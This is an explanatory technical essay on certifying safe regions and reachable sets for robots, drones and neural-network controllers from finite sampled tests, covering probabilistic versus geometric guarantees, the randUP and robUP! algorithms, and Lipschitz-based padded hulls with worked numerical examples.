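# Certifying safe regions from sampled adversarial tests

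## What it means to certify a region as safe from tests

Safety validation means checking, usually before deployment, that a system will behave safely in the conditions it will meet. Engineers do much of this by running an aircraft controller, a robot or a neural network on a finite number of inputs, most often in a simulator, and recording where it fails. From these records they can draw a boundary between the failures and a region that they declare safe. That region contains infinitely many conditions, of which they have tested perhaps a thousand. How far the declaration can be trusted depends on how they chose those tests and on what they know about the system's behaviour between the tested conditions.

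A delivery drone flying down a corridor has to cope with noise in its position sensor and a delay between each sensor reading and the motors' response. Each test fixes a noise level and a delay, so an input x is a point in a plane. The safety score f(x) could be the drone's smallest distance from a wall during the flight, and the threshold h could be half a metre. The safe region is then the set of all x with f(x) ≥ h, and the failure boundary is the curve that separates it from the failures. The safe region probably fills the corner of the plane where noise is low and delay is short. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) set up the problem in much the same way in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. They call an input whose score falls below the threshold a counterexample, and they name the distance of closest approach as a common score for collision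 avoidance. The methods they survey treat the system as a black box, meaning that the tester supplies inputs and watches outputs without using any knowledge of what happens inside.

Noise makes certification harder because two flights at the same noise level can end differently. One remedy is to treat the whole sequence of disturbances as part of the input, which makes each outcome repeatable but the input space enormous. Another is to define the boundary by average outcomes. In *ROBOGATE*, Kim (2026) tested robot arms on pick-and-place tasks and put the failure boundary where the expected success rate is 50%. The formula Kim fitted to simulated trials puts this boundary at a friction of about 0.56 for a half-kilogram object and 0.82 for a one-kilogram object. Successes and failures occur on both sides of such a boundary. Just inside it, the robot still drops or misses the object almost half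 the time, and even the zone Kim labels "safe" starts at a success rate of 70%.

Testers can draw inputs at random or use adversarial sampling, which means choosing each new test because it is likely to reveal a failure or enlarge the known set of outcomes. Adversarial sampling usually finds more failures on the same budget, but it also changes what it means to find none.

### Four claims behind the word "safe"

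A tester who calls a region safe may mean that the tests found no failures there, that failures are rare under some stated distribution of inputs, that the estimated safe region is geometrically close to the true one, or that the region contains no failures at all. People easily confuse these claims, and evidence for one can be useless for another.

A null result, a round of testing in which no failure appeared, shows only that the system passed those tests. Corso and colleagues write that confidence in a system grows as further sampling turns up no failures. This is reasonable, but the growth can't be quantified without knowing how the tester chose the samples. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), gives the example of ChatGPT. Its evaluators examined it for several months before release, but users found ways around its safeguards within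 a day.

The claim that failures are rare is a probability-mass guarantee, so it depends on a distribution over operating conditions. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) tested a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's camera. They varied the angle of the approach from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance to the runway from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. Their adversarial search ran 999 tests, and the detector missed the runway in 571 of them. Yet they estimated the probability of failure in operation at 0.0058, which means that 999 tests drawn at random from their model of normal flying would have produced about six failures. The figures differ because the search targeted conditions where the detector was likely to fail, whereas the estimate weights each condition by how often a landing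 aircraft should meet it, with approach angles clustered tightly around 3 degrees. Moss and colleagues stress that a different model of operations would give a different probability. Such a model can also go out of date. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that had no failures in testing, but whose failure rate rises because human drivers learn to drive more aggressively around it.

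Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, give a guarantee of this type for a "safe operating region". They trained neural controllers for a cart that balances a pole and for a quadrotor, in one version with noise added to the sensor readings, and enlarged the region of starting states step by step as long as fresh random tests showed no violation. They certify with at least 99% confidence that a run starting at a uniformly random point of the region, under the modelled disturbances, has at most a 1% probability of breaking a safety limit or falling short of a stated performance level. The resulting regions are larger than those certified by a mathematical argument about a linear model of each machine, by a factor of 6.14 for the cart and 224.04 for the quadrotor.

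If those ratios compare volumes, both amount to an average stretch of about 57% along each axis, because the cart has four state variables and the quadrotor has twelve. Part of the gain comes from the neural controller, since the mathematical argument covers a simpler linear one. Another part comes from the weaker safety requirement, since a region that may contain 1% failures can be larger than one that may contain none.

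Geometric closeness is a separate matter again. The usual measure is the Hausdorff distance: for every point of either set, find the distance to the nearest point of the other set, and take the largest value that occurs. In symbols,

d_H(A, B) = max { sup over a in A of d(a, B), sup over b in B of d(b, A) }.

Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, explain why a small missed probability does not guarantee a small Hausdorff distance. If the true set is a disc of radius 1 with a spike 3 units long and 0.01 wide, the spike holds less than 1% of the total area. An estimate that consists of the disc alone captures more than 99% of uniformly drawn points, but its Hausdorff distance from the true set is 3. The mismatch is worse in high dimensions. In a twelve-dimensional region such as the quadrotor's, a pocket of the same shape and half the width takes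 up 1/4096 of the volume, or about 0.02%, so an estimate can miss the whole pocket and still satisfy a certificate that tolerates 1%. Liu and colleagues conclude that a probability guarantee gives geometric information only when every small neighbourhood in the set holds some minimum share of the probability. Ensuring that minimum requires assumptions about the smoothness of the system and of the set's boundary.

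The last claim, that no failure exists in the region, means that f(x) ≥ h for every x in it. Formal verification aims to establish this by modeling the system mathematically and either finding a counterexample or proving that there is none. It is hard to apply to large systems because it must account for every possible execution. Black-box tests alone cannot prove the claim over a continuous range of inputs, since any finite set of tests leaves some inputs untested.

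### A pocket that a hundred tests miss

The simplest example has one stress parameter, the drone's delay, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose the drone is safe except when the delay is between 0.40 and 0.41. Delays in that range match the rhythm of the drone's wobble and amplify it. This failure pocket fills 1% of the interval.

A tester draws 100 delays uniformly at random. Each draw misses the pocket with probability 0.99, and the draws are independent, so all of them miss it with probability

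0.99^100 ≈ 0.366.

In about 37% of such campaigns, then, the tester sees a hundred successes and no failures. To push the chance of a miss below 5% takes 299 tests. If the pocket were a tenth as wide, 100 tests would miss it about 90% of the time. (The 37% is the chance of a clean record given that the pocket exists. It is not the chance that a pocket exists given a clean record, which depends on how plausible such pockets were to begin with.)

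If the tester with the clean record declares the whole interval safe, the claim that no failure exists is false, because a drone with a delay of 0.405 hits the wall. The null result is still true, and so is the claim that failures occur in at most 1% of uniformly drawn cases. The error in the geometric claim is also small. The true safe region is the interval with a small hole in it, and every point of the hole lies within 0.005 of a safe point, so the Hausdorff distance between the declared region and the true one is only 0.005.

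Adversarial sampling may find the pocket sooner, or it may never go near it. A search that follows the falling score towards a known failure region is not directed towards isolated pockets elsewhere. The formula 0.99^n no longer gives its chance of a miss, because its tests are not independent uniform draws. Moss and colleagues observed a version of this problem in a toy example with two separate square failure regions. With 90 tests, a search that only refined the failure boundary produced failures in 41% of its tests, but its estimate of the failure probability was wrong by 94%. It had concentrated on one failure region at the expense of the other. A search that only explored uncertain areas produced failures in 4.4% of its tests, and its estimate was wrong by about 4%. Their full method, which combines exploration with two kinds of targeted search, had a slightly lower error of 3.6%.

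### Which error is dangerous

An estimated set can be too large or too small, and which of the two hurts people depends on what the set describes.

Overstating a safe region of inputs is dangerous, because somebody will fly the drone at a noise level and delay that the map wrongly shows as safe. Understating the region hurts nobody, but operators will keep the drone on the ground in conditions it could have handled.

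A reachable set contains every outcome a system can produce from given starting conditions and disturbances. For the drone, this means every position it could occupy ten seconds from now, given the wind and the weight of its parcel. A planner checks that the set touches no obstacle. The dangerous error is therefore the opposite one, making the set too small, because the drone could then turn up somewhere the planner had ruled out. Making the set too large only makes the planner too cautious.

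Sampling tends to err on the dangerous side in both problems. In the map of safe inputs, the tester fills the gaps between successful tests with more success. In the reachable set, every sampled outcome lies inside the true set, so the samples can never stick out beyond its edge. Lew and Pavone (2020), in *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*, estimate reachable sets by simulating many random disturbances and taking the convex hull of the resulting states, that is, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. When the true set is itself convex, a ball for instance, the hull is always a subset of it, which they acknowledge could be a limitation "especially for safety critical applications". (When the true set has dents or holes, the hull can fill them in, and that error is harmless apart from the extra caution.)

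If an estimate of a reachable set lies within Hausdorff distance r of the truth, enlarging it by r in every direction gives a set that contains the truth. *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis* (Lew, Janson and colleagues, 2021) adds such a margin to the hull. Trimming r from the edge of an estimated safe region does not guarantee that the rest is safe. In the example above, the declared interval was within 0.005 of the true safe region, but trimming 0.005 from each end leaves the pocket inside the interval. The tester needs a close estimate of the set of failures, which can then be padded like a reachable set, but the tests in the example found no failures to pad.

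### Guarantees in the limit and after finitely many tests

Let Ŝ_N be an estimate of a true set S, built from N tests. An asymptotic guarantee is a proof that the estimate becomes correct as the number of tests grows without limit, meaning that d_H(Ŝ_N, S) → 0 with probability 1 as N → ∞. A finite-sample guarantee bounds the error after a given number of tests, meaning that d_H(Ŝ_N, S) ≤ r with probability at least 1 − δ whenever N is at or above a threshold that can be calculated from r and δ. The same distinction applies to probability-mass guarantees, with a missed probability in place of the distance.

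In the pocket example, the asymptotic statement requires only that the pocket have some width w above zero. N uniform tests then find it with probability 1 − (1 − w)^N, which tends to 1 as N grows. But we can't calculate how many tests are enough without a lower bound on w, which the tests themselves cannot provide. If a separate argument showed that no pocket could be narrower than 1% of the interval, 101 evenly spaced tests would be sure to hit any pocket, and finding no failures would prove the interval safe.

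Lew and colleagues prove an asymptotic theorem and a finite-sample theorem for nearly the same algorithm. The asymptotic theorem assumes little more than that the system responds continuously to its inputs and that sampled outcomes have some chance of landing near every part of the reachable set's boundary. The finite-sample theorem also assumes a limit on how fast the output can change with the input. Lew and Pavone's earlier method has only an asymptotic guarantee. When they used it to plan a simulated spacecraft's path around obstacles, they acknowledged that they could not guarantee the path was safe for all possible parameters, because their guarantee holds only as the number of samples goes to infinity.

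### The verifier levels of "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI"

Dalrymple and colleagues want AI systems to have quantitative safety guarantees. Their approach combines a model of the world, a formal specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the system against the specification. They sort verifiers into eleven levels.

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee |
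| 1 | Ad hoc testing |
| 2 | A standard set of tests, comparable across systems |
| 3 | Test templates filled in at random to widen coverage |
| 4 | Automated red-teaming: a tool chooses new inputs in the light of the system's earlier responses |
| 5 | The same, with access to the system's internal states |
| 6 | Asymptotic coverage: run forever, the procedure would cover every possible input |
| 7 | Asymptotic coverage combined with the internal access of level 5, so that likely trouble spots come first |
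| 8 | Level 7 plus a convergence bound: a formula for how much of the space remains uncovered after a finite run |
| 9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero |
| 10 | Level 9 with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

In their view, a strong guarantee requires a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. They propose this ranking based on how much safety each approach would grant "if successfully implemented", and no experiment supports the order. The cutoff at level 8 is also less firm than it looks, because their definition of a guaranteed safe system accepts an asymptotic guarantee as a form of assurance.

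The levels reflect both how hard the verifier searches and what it can state afterwards, and these need not rise together. Curcio and colleagues check each finished controller using only fresh random draws. This gives them an upper bound on the probability of failure, which resembles level 9, although the bound holds with 99% confidence and only for the distribution they sampled. A level 7 verifier searches using gradients and the system's internals, so it will probably find a given failure much sooner. But if it has found none after ten thousand tests, it can report only that null result and a guarantee that holds as the number of tests approaches infinity.

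## Why a sampled region is guaranteed only in the limit

The source of an asymptotic guarantee is easy to see in Lew and Pavone's method for estimating reachable sets, because the algorithm has three steps and the proof takes about a page. They call the basic algorithm randUP, where UP stands for uncertainty propagation. A second version, robUP!, adds adversarial sampling.

### The randUP algorithm

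The system moves in discrete time steps. Its next state depends on its current state x, a control input u, some parameters θ that stay fixed during a run, and a disturbance w that changes from step to step:

x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, θ, w_k).

For a delivery drone, x could be its position and velocity, θ the mass of the parcel, and w the wind. The engineer knows the bounds of each uncertain quantity but not how likely the values between the bounds are. randUP then works as follows:

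1. Draw M random combinations of starting state, controls, parameters and disturbances from within their bounds.
2. Run the system forward from each combination and record the state at every time step.
3. At each time step, take the convex hull of the M recorded states.

Each run uses a single θ throughout, which avoids an error that many other methods make. Suppose a state starts at 1 and each step multiplies it by θ, which is either 1 or 2. After two steps the state is 1 or 4. A method that computes the reachable set one step at a time and lets θ change between steps will also include 2, which the state cannot reach.

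In the first step, the engineer can sample from almost any distribution, including one that favours extreme values, because the aim is to find every possible outcome, not to measure how often each occurs.

### The convergence theorem

Write X_k for the true reachable set at step k, Co(X_k) for its convex hull, and X̂_k^M for the hull of the M simulated states. Lew and Pavone assume that f is continuous and that the sets of possible inputs are closed and bounded. They put two further conditions on the sampling. The draws must be independent and come from the same distribution, and a run must have a positive probability of landing in any open set G that contains a reachable state, however small G is. Then, with probability 1,

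d_H(X̂_k^M, Co(X_k)) → 0 as M → ∞.

The second condition is usually easy to meet, but it can fail. If parcels weigh anything up to 2 kg, except for one product that weighs exactly 5 kg, a sampler that draws from a continuous distribution will never pick 5 kg, so the hull will converge to the wrong set. When the inputs form separate pieces like this, Lew and Pavone suggest running the algorithm on each piece and combining the results. Lew and colleagues later showed that only the neighbourhoods of boundary points need positive probability, because interior points do not affect the hull.

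The proof treats the hull as a random set, one that varies with each batch of draws. By a general theorem, random closed sets converge to a fixed set S with probability 1 exactly when they meet two conditions. If a closed and bounded set K does not touch S, the random sets may touch K only finitely many times, which stops the estimate from staying too large. If an open set G does touch S, the random sets may miss G only finitely many times, which stops the estimate from staying too small.

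For randUP the first requirement is immediate. Every simulated state is reachable, so every hull lies inside Co(X_k) and never touches K. For the second, take a small patch G around a reachable state and let α be the probability that a single run lands in it. All M runs miss the patch with probability

(1 − α)^M,

which tends to zero because α is positive. Some run therefore lands in the patch sooner or later, with probability 1. From then on every hull contains that state, because adding points can only enlarge a hull.

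Reachable sets with holes or dents need one more step. A patch inside a hole belongs to Co(X_k), yet no run ever lands there, so α is zero. Lew and Pavone's written proof passes over this case. Lew and colleagues deal with it by choosing two boundary points whose connecting line crosses the patch and waiting for runs to land near both. (Two points are not always enough in three or more dimensions. The centre of a tetrahedron, for instance, lies on no line between two of its corners. But n + 1 points suffice in n dimensions, and the rest of the argument carries over.)

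The proof uses only the fact that α is above zero, and the theorem for randUP gives no lower bound on α. The value of α depends on the patch, the sampling distribution and everything the system does between input and outcome. Without a lower bound, nobody can work out how many runs are enough, as with the width of the pocket in the delay example.

### Why every finite stage can be wrong

Suppose the drone's sideways drift can be anything from 0 to 1 metre, and that random runs produce drifts spread uniformly over this range. The hull of M runs is the interval from the smallest drift to the largest. The M points cut the range into M + 1 gaps, each with an expected length of 1/(M + 1), and the hull covers all of them except the first and the last. Its expected length is therefore

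1 − 2/(M + 1) = (M − 1)/(M + 1).

That is 0.82 after ten runs, 0.98 after a hundred and 0.998 after a thousand. It is never 1, because a random draw has zero probability of hitting an endpoint exactly. The hull is therefore always smaller than the true reachable set, which is the dangerous direction for an error. If there is a wall at a drift of 0.99 metres, there is about a 37% chance that all of a hundred runs stop short of it, the same as the chance that a hundred tests miss the 1% pocket. The planner is then given a reachable set that is clear of the wall.

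The hull grows this quickly only because the outcomes are uniform. Suppose instead that the drift equals the smallest of ten independent gusts, each uniform between 0 and 1. The reachable set is still the whole interval and the theorem still applies, but a drift near 1 now requires all ten gusts to be near 1. After 1,000 runs, the largest drift is about 0.52 on average. Another 1,000 runs extend the hull by only about 0.03, which a tester could easily mistake for convergence. It takes about six billion runs for the largest drift to average 0.9.

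Liu and colleagues measured a similar effect. They started a simple system from random points in a disc and fitted a polynomial contour around the endpoints to estimate the set of reachable states, an ellipse about 5.4 units long and 2 units high. They drew the starting points from three distributions, all of which gave every part of the disc a positive probability. One was uniform, and the other two thinned out towards the edge. After a million runs, the mean Hausdorff error was 0.0068 with uniform sampling, and 0.0605 and 0.18 with the other two.

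The shape of the set also affects how fast the error shrinks. In *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) compared planar sets that had ordinary corners with one that narrowed to a sharp tip. That last set falls outside the conditions of their finite-sample theorem, but its error still shrank, so an estimate can converge even when no known bound covers it. The error fell roughly in proportion to N^(−0.34) for N runs, more slowly than for the other sets, whose exponents were between −0.46 and −0.49.

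The hull also fills the region more slowly in higher dimensions. According to *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (2020), the number of uniform draws needed for the hull to fill nearly all of a d-dimensional ball grows roughly as d^(d/2). If we treat that rate as a count, it gives about three million draws for d = 12. Fewer draws are enough for a cube, where the number needed grows exponentially with d. Chakraborti, Tkocz and Vritsiou (2020), in *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes*, prove that at least exponentially many draws are necessary for a broad family of distributions on convex sets, including uniform ones.

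When the true set is not convex, the hull can be too large in one place and too small in another. Suppose the wind can carry the drone to any point on a ring of radius 1 metre around a pillar, but never to the middle. The hull of the simulated positions is a polygon with its corners on the ring. It wrongly includes the pillar, so a planner may reject a safe flight. It also leaves out the parts of the ring that lie outside the polygon's edges, so the planner may accept a flight in which the drone could hit an obstacle there.

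More runs remove only the error at the edges. As M grows, the polygon approaches the full disc, whose centre is 1 metre from the nearest reachable position, so its Hausdorff distance from the true ring tends to 1 metre rather than zero. Lew and Pavone accept this because path planners usually work with convex sets anyway. They also discuss using a union of small balls around the samples instead, but choosing the radius requires knowing how smooth the system or the set's boundary is.

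### Adversarial sampling with robUP!

A run that lands inside the current hull does not enlarge it, so Lew and Pavone look for inputs whose outcomes fall outside it. They compare this to the search for adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a neural network misclassifies them. The current hull acts as a classifier that labels states inside it reachable and states outside it unreachable, so it misclassifies any reachable state outside it.

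Ideally, the search would aim for the largest gap between the hull and the true set, but the true set is unknown. robUP! aims instead for outcomes far from the centre of the existing ones. If z is a complete set of inputs for one run of N steps, the objective is

L(z) = (1/N) Σ_k (x_k(z) − c_k)ᵀ Q_k (x_k(z) − c_k),

where c_k is the centre of the current hull at step k and Q_k is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the states found so far. The matrix adjusts for the shape of the cloud. If the states spread ten times as far east to west as north to south, one metre north counts for as much as ten metres east.

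The algorithm starts from M random draws, as randUP does, and then repeats four operations:

1. Move each input a small step along the gradient of L, the direction in which L rises fastest. This requires f to be differentiable.
2. Project any input that has left its permitted range back to the nearest permitted value.
3. Run the system again from the new inputs.
4. Add the new outcomes to all the earlier ones.

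After n_adv rounds it takes the convex hull of everything, including the outcomes of the original random draws.

The projection and the union keep the convergence guarantee intact. Because of the projection, every run uses possible inputs, so no outcome can lie outside Co(X_k). Because of the union, the final hull contains the hull that randUP would have produced from the same initial draws. So

randUP hull ⊆ robUP! hull ⊆ Co(X_k).

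As M grows, the randUP hull converges to Co(X_k). The robUP! hull lies between the randUP hull and Co(X_k), so it must converge to Co(X_k) too, and this guarantee comes entirely from the random draws.

If M stays fixed and only the number of gradient steps grows, there is no such guarantee. The steps can work very well. In the example with uniform drifts, if the drift equals the input, they move inputs above the centre to 1 and inputs below it to 0, so two different draws are enough to recover the whole interval. But suppose the drift varies smoothly between 0 and 0.6 except at delays between 0.40 and 0.41, where it spikes to 1. Outside that range, the gradient contains no information about the spike. If the initial draws all miss it, the search may settle on lower peaks no matter how many gradient steps it takes.

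Lew and Pavone saw a milder form of this when they applied up to five adversarial steps to a planar spacecraft. More steps concentrated the samples nearer the boundary of the reachable set but did not necessarily enlarge the hull. Liu and colleagues later found that adversarial steps can even reduce coverage when the total number of runs is very small.

### Three experiments

Lew and Pavone first tested a linear system in three and four dimensions, in which the next state is the sum of a starting state and a control, each drawn from a box. The reachable set is a larger box of known size, so they could measure what share of its volume each method covered. With a single adversarial step, robUP! covered significantly more than randUP. It also beat an earlier sampling method that guarantees a chosen level of volume coverage but requires the volume and surface area of the reachable set in advance.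 A linear system suits robUP! particularly well, since pushing an input outwards also pushes the outcome outwards.

The second system was a neural network with two hidden layers of 128 units, trained to imitate a simple linear system with a four-dimensional state. Its error was below 10⁻⁷, so the true volume could again be calculated. Over 100 choices of starting set and control sequence, both methods covered a shrinking share of the reachable set as the ten-step prediction went on, but robUP! consistently covered more than randUP. The adversarial steps made robUP! slower, however. In unoptimised code, it took 648 milliseconds with 1,000 initial samples, while randUP processed 10,000 samples in 120 milliseconds. An engineer with a time limit could therefore use the same time to draw many more random samples.

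This experiment also shows why engineers might accept a method without a finite-sample guarantee. Lew and Pavone compared their method with one that computes ellipsoids guaranteed to contain the whole reachable set. Even with the system's exact Lipschitz constant, those ellipsoids grew too large to be useful over longer predictions.

The third experiment used robUP! to plan a path for a simulated spacecraft past three cylindrical obstacles. The state had 13 dimensions, covering position, velocity, orientation and rotation. The spacecraft's mass was uncertain, between 7.1 and 7.3 kg, as were its moments of inertia and the disturbance at each step, so a single run involved more than 260 uncertain numbers. With M = 100 and one adversarial step, planning took 875 milliseconds on a laptop.

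Lew and Pavone chose these settings after 500 randomised trials, in which more samples and more steps did not drastically increase the volume of positions covered. They compared each volume with the one found at the largest settings they tried, not with the true volume. As the example with ten gusts shows, the hull's growth can slow long before its volume is close to the true one. The planner drew rectangular boxes around the samples, which added some caution, but the size of the boxes still depended on the most extreme sampled outcomes. Because the theorem they relied on was only asymptotic, Lew and Pavone could not guarantee that the path was safe.

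### What an asymptotic guarantee is good for

A sampled reachable set can show that a plan is unsafe long before it can show that one is safe. Every simulated run uses possible inputs, so if one run hits an obstacle, the plan is unsafe in the model, whatever the value of M. If the true reachable set is convex, every point in the hull is also reachable, so any overlap between the hull and an obstacle proves that some combination of parameters and disturbances leads to a collision. Engineers call the search for such failures falsification.

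Lew and Pavone used their planner to reject whole groups of paths that pass the obstacles on the same sides. The optimiser did not converge when it started from a path to the left, but it found a path when it started from a straight line. Failure to converge is weaker evidence against a group than a simulated collision, because an optimiser can fail even when a good path exists, and the boxes around the samples may rule out paths that would have worked. However, a wrong rejection only makes the spacecraft take a detour.

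The engineer can also use the runs that come closest to an obstacle to identify which conditions to worry about. At the eighth time step of the planned path, the closest run had the lowest permitted mass and the highest inertia. At the fourteenth, the closest run had the highest mass and the lowest inertia. The disturbances also pushed in opposite directions in the two runs, so no single worst case would have covered both.

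An engineer who tests only the extreme values of every parameter will try delays of 0 and 1 and miss the pocket between them, however many tests they run. By a convergence theorem, random draws from the full range will eventually find the pocket, so randUP cannot miss it forever.

Asymptotic methods can also serve as a baseline for checking faster ones offline. Lew and colleagues used one this way to compare several methods on a small neural-network controller for a system with two state variables. They treated the hull of a million samples as the true reachable set and measured the other methods' errors against it. Most of those methods used about a thousand samples. This is reasonable for such a small system and a short prediction, but the baseline has its own error, which the convergence theorem does not bound. Lew and colleagues point out that without a smoothness assumption, one can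 construct systems that need arbitrarily many samples for a given accuracy.

### A safety measure that needs infinite sampling

Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019), in *A Learnable Safety Measure*, prove a convergence result for safe actions instead of reachable states. They want a robot to learn which actions in each state let it avoid failure forever. Their simplest example is a spaceship hovering above the ground, where gravity grows stronger as it descends. At one height, the ship is still in the air, but even full thrust can't prevent a crash. At the next height up, exactly one action keeps it safe. The safety measure of a state is the number of safe actions, or their volume if the actions form a continuous range, so it is zero for every state from which failure is unavoidable.

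The robot begins with an estimate for every pair of state and action. When it tries an action, it sets the estimate for that pair to zero if the action fails, and otherwise replaces it with the current estimate of the safety measure of the state it reaches. Heim and colleagues prove that, for systems with finitely many states and actions, infinite random sampling of these pairs brings the estimates to the correct value of zero for every action that leads to certain failure. The proof works backwards from failure, starting with states where every action fails immediately, then states where the robot can survive one step longer, and so on. A state several steps from an unavoidable crash can look safe even after the robot has tried every action there, because its estimate depends on later states whose own estimates are still too high.

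To make the estimates for safe actions converge as well, the robot must start with values at least as high as the true ones. Otherwise it could wrongly rule out a safe action. But with this optimistic start, any error before convergence overstates safety, so a region computed before then may not be safe.

Heim and colleagues call infinite sampling and optimistic starts impractical. In their simulations, they modelled the safety measure with a Gaussian process, which estimates values at untried points and how uncertain those estimates are, and they chose actions from a more cautious estimate of the safe set. This reduces failures during learning but gives up the guarantee of convergence to the true measure. They tested the method on a spaceship with continuous heights and thrusts and on a model of a running robot with a springy leg. After 250 samples for the spaceship and 500 for the robot,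 the estimates were close to the true safe sets, computed by brute force. The failure rate during learning was 8% in both cases, or roughly 20 and 40 failures. They recommend the method for systems where failures are "costly but not critical".

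## How smoothness assumptions cover the space between tests

The hundred clean tests in the delay example could not rule out a failure between them, because the score might plunge and recover within a gap of any width. A Lipschitz constant limits such plunges. If moving the input by a distance d changes the score f by at most L times d, then the score at any input y is at least f(x) − L·d(x, y), where x is an input already tested. This stays at or above the threshold h whenever

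d(x, y) ≤ (f(x) − h) / L.

A single passed test therefore certifies all inputs in a ball around x whose radius is the test's margin divided by L.

Suppose a drone with a delay of 0.3 clears the wall by 0.8 metres. The threshold is 0.5 metres, so the margin is 0.3 metres. If L is 2 metres per unit of delay, the radius is 0.15, and this flight certifies every delay from 0.15 to 0.45. Four flights with the same clearance could cover the whole interval from 0 to 1.

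But the certified range includes the pocket between 0.40 and 0.41, where the drone fails, so L can't be 2. If the clearance falls from 0.5 metres at the pocket's edge to zero at its centre, a distance of 0.005, then L is at least 100. With L = 100, the flight certifies a radius of only 0.003. Covering the interval would take 167 flights spaced 0.006 apart, so at least one would fall in the pocket and reveal it.

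An L of 2 still allows pockets this narrow if they are shallow. For example, the clearance could dip to 0.49 metres at a delay of 0.405. A flight at a delay of 0.38 could then clear the wall by at most 0.54 metres, which certifies a radius of at most 0.02, too small to reach the pocket. When L is correct, tests near any pocket score low enough that their certified balls don't reach it.

### Smooth systems and smooth boundaries

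The same reasoning applies to reachable sets, but there the tester has to consider two kinds of smoothness, either of which can fail while the other holds. The system is smooth if the outcome F(x) changes slowly as the input x moves, and a set is smooth if its boundary has no spikes or sharp corners.

Suppose the inputs form the unit disc and the system returns each input unchanged, so L = 1. About one uniform draw in 52 lands within 0.2 of any given point on the disc's edge. Adding the spike from the earlier example, 3 units long and 0.01 wide, leaves the system just as smooth, but only about one draw in 1,600 lands within 0.2 of the spike's tip, because there is so little area there.

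Suppose instead that the input set is the disc without the spike, which is smooth, but the system moves one point on the disc's edge 3 units outwards, with the effect fading to nothing at a distance of 0.01 from that point. The reachable set still has a thin spike, but it now comes from the system rather than the shape of the input set. L is about 300, and only about one draw in 4.5 million produces an outcome within 0.2 of the spike's tip.

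A tester who sees only the outcomes has to make assumptions about the boundary of the reachable set, which is what they are trying to find. Assumptions about the input set and the system are easier to check, since the tester usually chose the input set and may have a model of the system.

### Padded hulls

In their 2021 paper, Lew and colleagues turn these assumptions into a guarantee for a finite number of draws. Their algorithm takes the convex hull of M sampled outcomes, as randUP does, and pads it by a distance ε in every direction. The theorem needs two quantities besides L. D is the smallest number of balls of radius ε/(2L) that cover the boundary of the input set. Λ is a lower bound on the probability that a single draw lands within ε/(2L) of a given boundary point, whichever point that is. With probability at least

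1 − D·(1 − Λ)^M,

the unpadded hull lies within Hausdorff distance ε of the hull of the true reachable set, and the padded hull contains the whole reachable set.

The proof is short:

1. Cover the boundary of the input set with D balls of radius ε/(2L).
2. For any one ball, all M draws miss the neighbourhood of its centre with probability at most (1 − Λ)^M. The chance that this happens for at least one of the D balls is at most D times as large.
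3. If it happens for none of them, every boundary input is within ε/(2L) of a centre, and that centre is within ε/(2L) of a draw. So every boundary input is within ε/L of a draw.
4. Moving an input by ε/L moves its outcome by at most ε. The outcomes of all boundary inputs therefore lie within ε of a sampled outcome, and padding the hull by ε takes them in.

For the unit disc with padding 0.2 and 95% confidence, the formula gives these numbers:

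| L | Where the tester draws inputs | D | Λ | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Uniformly over the disc | 32 | 0.0049 | 1,318 |
| 1 | Uniformly on its edge | 32 | 0.032 | 200 |
| 10 | Uniformly over the disc | 315 | 0.00005 | about 175,300 |
| 10 | Uniformly on its edge | 315 | 0.0032 | about 2,740 |

With L = 10, a draw must land within 0.01 of a boundary point instead of 0.1. The target has a hundredth of the area, so the tester needs over a hundred times as many draws from the disc. When the draws come from the edge, the target shrinks only tenfold. Attaching the spike while keeping L = 1 raises the first figure from 1,318 to about 22,000, because Λ must also hold at the tip.

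Step 4 requires every boundary point of the reachable set to be the outcome of some boundary input. This can fail when the system maps different inputs to the same outcome. For example, if the input ranges from −1 to 1 and the outcome is its square, the reachable set runs from 0 to 1, but the outcome 0 comes from the middle of the input range. A tester who draws only the two endpoints sees the outcome 1 every time. When this condition is in doubt, the tester can cover the whole input set in step 1 and draw from all of it. For the disc with L = 1, that raises the number of uniform draws only modestly, to about 1,600, but it rules out drawing only on the edge, which takes fewer draws.

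Lew and colleagues applied the theorem to a small neural-network controller. With L = 1 and padding of 0.02, 1,400 samples from the boundary of the rectangle of starting states are enough for the padded hull to contain the reachable set with probability at least 0.9999. On the same controller, they compared the method with ReachLP, a formal tool that bounds the output of each layer of the network. ReachLP never leaves out a reachable state, but its sets were larger and overestimated the reachable set by more with each step of the prediction.

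They also used padded hulls to steer a real robot that floats on a table and imitates a spacecraft. Its mass could be anything from 10 to 18 kg, and the tilt of the table added an unknown force. With 1,000 draws and padding of 0.03, the controller replanned ten times a second, and the robot reached its goal without a collision. With a controller that assumed a mass of 14 kg and a level table, the robot hit an obstacle. The method is fast enough for a real robot, but one successful run is little evidence that a guarantee holds.

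### Reach and rolling balls

The theorem's bound is loose for smooth sets. For the disc with L = 1, it guarantees that 200 draws on the edge give a hull within 0.2 of the true set. For the system that leaves its inputs unchanged, a direct calculation puts the hull within about 0.008 with 95% probability. The theorem uses only the distance from each boundary outcome to the nearest sampled one. It doesn't account for the hull's straight edges between neighbouring samples, which stay very close to a gently curved boundary.

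To use a smoothness assumption, the tester needs a measure of how gently a boundary curves, such as reach. A set's medial axis consists of the points that have two or more nearest points in the set, and the set's reach is the smallest distance from the set to that axis. A circle of radius 1, taken as a curve without its interior, has reach 1, because every point on it is equally near to its centre. A solid shape with a notch cut into it has reach zero, because points arbitrarily close to the notch's corner can be equally near to both sides. Convex sets have infinite reach, even those with sharp corners, such as a solid square.

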